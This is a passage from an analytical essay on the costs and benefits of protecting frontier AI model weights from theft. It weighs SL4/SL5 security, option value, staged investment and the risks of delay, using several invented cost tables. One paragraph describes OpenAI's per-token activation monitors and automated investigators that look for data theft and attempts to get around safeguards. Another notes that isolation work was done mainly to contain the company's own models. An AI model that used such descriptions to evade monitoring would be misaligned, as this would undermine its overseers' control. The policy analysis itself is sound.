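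The argument is much weaker for harm that a thief needs to cause only once. Someone who uses a stolen model to design a weapon in the first month keeps the design, and a state that uses one to improve its own training methods keeps the improvements. Defenders also have time to find and fix flaws while an ability stays private, and a theft could take that time away. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

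*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models what happens as better hardware, better algorithms and the spread of knowledge make a capability cheaper to reproduce. In this analysis, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the gap widens between how many want it and how many a government is willing to allow. If it is right, even perfect security for one company's weights can only delay the capability's spread, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with the time.

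### What too much security costs

OpenAI disclosed some of its costs in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the first warning about Astra. The best-known figure, an overhead of about 20 percent of the monitored inference compute, is a poor guide to the cost of protecting weights. In the system OpenAI described, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. Copying a weights file doesn't make the model generate anything, so these detectors would have nothing to inspect unless the thief used one of the company's own models to do it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that the 20 percent figure reflects internal research.

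The table separates the costs by how much they help against theft. The last column is a judgment based on what each measure does.

| Measure | Cost OpenAI disclosed | Protection against theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models | About 20% of the inference compute monitored | Little |
| Stronger isolation of research systems | "Great cost and delays," no figure | Some |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Some, because the company strengthened its systems during the pause |
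| Stronger protection and encryption of weights | No figure | Direct |

Mixing up these costs could change a decision. If a company spent $5 billion a year on monitored inference, a 20 percent overhead would be $1 billion. Adding that to the $1 billion upgrade in the first example would raise the break-even chance of danger from 5 to 10 percent, even though the extra money would do almost nothing to prevent theft.

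The isolation work is more relevant. Right after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the paused jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Having fewer shared services and fewer permanent access rights would also make it harder for an outside thief to move through the network. But OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own models, so only part of the delay can be attributed to weight security.

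For SL4 and SL5, the effect on research speed is mostly guesswork. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states, so there is no SL5 research program to measure. The requirements themselves suggest that the slowdown could be considerable:

- Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, all outside data waits in a separate area until it has passed automated checks and human review. People could not read a 15-trillion-token training set, so they would presumably have to review samples.
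- For reinforcement learning spread over several sites, Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying updates between them on physical drives once a day, an idea they call speculative.
- A limit on outgoing data affects researchers as well as thieves. At the 10 kilobytes a second used in an earlier example, a terabyte of recordings of a model's internal activity would take more than three years to leave the enclave.

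A developer can use a guess about the slowdown to estimate how much money and time it would lose. If it spends $10 billion a year on research, a 10 percent slowdown wastes about $1 billion, as much as the upgrade costs in the first example. A 30 percent slowdown lasting a year would put it 3.6 months behind schedule, which is nearly all of the four-month lead over open models.

Safety research could suffer more than other work. Researchers who look for dangerous behavior need to train variants of the strongest models, examine their internal workings and run many unplanned experiments. Waiting for approval before each one would slow them down badly. Doing more of the analysis inside the enclave would avoid the export limit, but they would still have to wait for approval.

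Security requirements for outside testers can also be too weak or too strict. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations of Astra. This is reasonable, since a poorly protected tester could become the easiest place to steal from. But a university group or small nonprofit may not be able to afford the controls, and if a company worked only with testers that could afford them, fewer people would check its claims.

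Strong security can also concentrate power. The government would own Nevo's SL5 data centers and run them with industry, and only vetted people needed to operate them could enter. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, the research organization Forethought warns that rapid AI progress could let some actors gain illegitimate power faster than regulators can keep up. Its warning is about fast progress, not security, but a small group working in strict secrecy would find it easier to hide an attempt to gain such power. Weaker security is a poor remedy because theft could shift power to a hostile state. A better one is to give clearance to outside auditors and public officials.

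### Which mistakes can be undone

A developer that protects a harmless model too strongly can't recover the research time or most of the money it spent, but those losses stop growing once it relaxes the controls. The harm from a stolen copy of a model can keep growing for as long as the copy is useful.

Economists have studied this kind of asymmetry since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why a planner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to destroy a natural area. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument simply. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it wild and decide in a second period. Development is permanent. The benefits in the second period depend on an unknown factor, θ, which the planner learns when that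 period begins.

Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for wild land, and let *E* stand for the average over the possible values of θ. Developing now is worth

*V*(1) = *B*₁(1) + *E*[*B*₂(1, θ)].

Waiting, learning θ and then choosing the better use is worth

*V*(0) = *B*₁(0) + *E*[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}].

A planner who ignores the chance to learn would instead choose the second-period use today, based on averages, and would value waiting at

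*V**(0) = *B*₁(0) + max{*E*[*B*₂(0, θ)], *E*[*B*₂(1, θ)]}.

The option value is *V*(0) − *V**(0). It is never negative, because choosing after learning θ is on average at least as good as choosing before. It doesn't depend on risk aversion.

Training a model under weak security resembles developing the land because it can expose the weights permanently, so option value is a reason to wait until protection is in place. But Fisher also showed that the same formula describes a firm deciding whether to build a factory whose cost it can't recover. An SL4 or SL5 facility resembles that factory, so option value is also a reason to delay construction until the developer knows more about its models. The developer has to compare what it would lose permanently in each case, because keeping the better choices open doesn't always mean adding more security.

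The OECD, an international body that advises governments on economic policy, makes a similar point about environmental rules. The costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. A fishing fleet, for example, has no other use if the fishery closes. The OECD adds that the theory applies only when there is a chance to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Waiting has no benefit if nothing useful will be learned before the deadline.

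### Spending in stages

Instead of building everything or nothing, a developer can often buy the items with the longest lead times now and decide about the rest once it has a better forecast. In another invented example, full protection costs $4 billion, including $0.5 billion for these long-lead items. The model has a 15 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, protection prevents an average loss of $20 billion, as in the first example (20 percent of $100 billion).

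| Plan | Model is dangerous (15%) | Model is harmless (85%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | Gain of $16 billion | Loss of $4 billion | Loss of $1 billion |
| Build nothing | No change | No change | No change |
| Buy long-lead items, then decide | Gain of $16 billion | Loss of $0.5 billion | Gain of about $2 billion |

Without the staged plan, the developer would do best to build nothing and accept the risk. The staged plan is worth about $2 billion more than building nothing because the developer pays for the rest of the security only when it needs it. The first payment makes sense if the chance of danger is above 3 percent, while building everything at once makes sense only above 20 percent.

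This assumes the developer will know for certain, at the second decision, whether the model is dangerous. In practice, the developer would have to rely on a forecast. If the forecast correctly flagged 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless ones, the staged plan would still gain about $1.2 billion. If the forecast were no better than chance, the developer would have no reason to complete the building and would lose the first $0.5 billion. By improving the forecast, small trial runs and better tests raise the value of money spent on long-lead items.

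The second decision must also come early enough for the developer to finish the remaining work before the run starts. If that work would still take a year after the first payment, the developer has less flexibility than it thinks.

The first payment should go to the long-lead items that the developer can't speed up later by spending more. Talks with chip makers are a good start because they cost little compared with building a data center. Ordinary software controls can usually wait, except those the developer needs for SL3 anyway.

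Pilot projects can also improve estimates of what strong security costs and how well it works. These estimates affect the decision as much as the forecast of the model does. Nevo would use small sites that run finished models to test security technology, train staff and solve design problems before anyone pays for a full facility. IFP recommends that US defense, intelligence and AI-testing bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

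### When waiting is also irreversible

Delay can also do permanent harm. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that reversibility is a matter of degree and that waiting can gradually reduce an action's benefits or make it too late to act at all. Postponing a run might give a less careful rival a permanent lead, which is the concern behind Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally.

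A developer can compare this risk with the risk of theft in dollars. Suppose it could delay its run by six months to finish the $1 billion upgrade. If the model has a 23 percent chance of being dangerous, the upgrade prevents an expected loss of 0.23 × $20 billion, or $4.6 billion. If the delay brings a 5 percent chance that a less careful rival takes a permanent lead, and that would cost the world $100 billion, the delay has an expected cost of $5 billion. Going ahead without the delay would then be slightly better. If the chance of losing the lead were 2 percent, the delay would have an expected cost of $2 billion and be worth it, even after paying for the upgrade.

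Developers tend to benefit from the higher figure, because it gives them a reason to keep training. They should have to explain who the rival is, how far behind it is and why the delay would let it overtake them. A six-month delay matters much more to a company that is two months ahead than to one that is a year ahead.

The conflict is also partly avoidable. A company faces this choice only if its security isn't ready when the run is due to start. If it buys items with long lead times early, strong protection will delay the run less.

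### The dispute over state-proof security

The first argument for starting on SL5 now is that it takes a long time. Nevo argues that if American national security depended on these systems tomorrow, the country would still be years away from being able to protect them. He doesn't expect the market to close the gap, because a company bears only part of the harm from weak security and falls behind its competitors if it invests heavily in security and they don't. He points to a Google DeepMind plan to apply only SL2 to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

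Nevo wants the country to develop the tools for SL5 but leave open when to use them, which he says would not in itself slow AI progress. The government could use the tools to protect systems it receives from companies, even if the companies don't use the tools themselves. His proposal is much easier to defend than requiring SL5 immediately for every frontier run, because most of the slowdown in research would depend on a later decision to use the tools.

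The most serious doubt about requiring SL5, shared by some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024, is whether it would work at all. Weights in daily use are harder to guard than weights in storage, and thousands of people may work on the buildings, chips and software around them. Companies under commercial pressure might also adopt a weaker version of the rules and call it SL5. This would add most of the inconvenience and give false confidence.

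Critics can add that a state may not need the weights. It can download an open model that is only months behind, or steal research methods, which RAND considers far harder to contain than weights. If SL5 slowed safety research, the developer could also understand its own model less well.

The decision rule helps show how much of the disagreement is about effectiveness. The table uses a cost of $30 billion, in line with Nevo's estimate for full-scale facilities, and invented values for everything else. The last column spreads the cost over five generations of models, since a secure data center can protect more than one generation.

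| Cut in the chance of theft | Loss from a theft | Break-even, one model | Break-even, five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | $1 trillion | 6% | 1.2% |
| 50 points | $100 billion | 60% | 12% |
| 2 points | $1 trillion | Never pays | 30% |
| 2 points | $100 billion | Never pays | Never pays |

If SL5 works and a theft could cost $1 trillion, even a small chance that the model will be dangerous justifies SL5. But SL5 is hard to justify at almost any price if it barely slows a determined state. Someone who considers SL5 unattainable can still support SL3 and probably SL4, because keeping out criminals and most state operations means fewer groups get a copy. An intelligence service that steals a model also has some reason to keep it from spreading, while a criminal may sell it to anyone.

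The two camps could therefore agree on pilots, which cost much less than full-scale facilities and would test the claim they disagree about most. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the login details of real insiders. If the attackers succeeded every time against a pilot site, the government could stop before paying for the full-scale version. If they usually failed, the critics' main objection would be much weaker, though a foreign service that had several years to work on an attack might still do better than the teams in a quarterly exercise.
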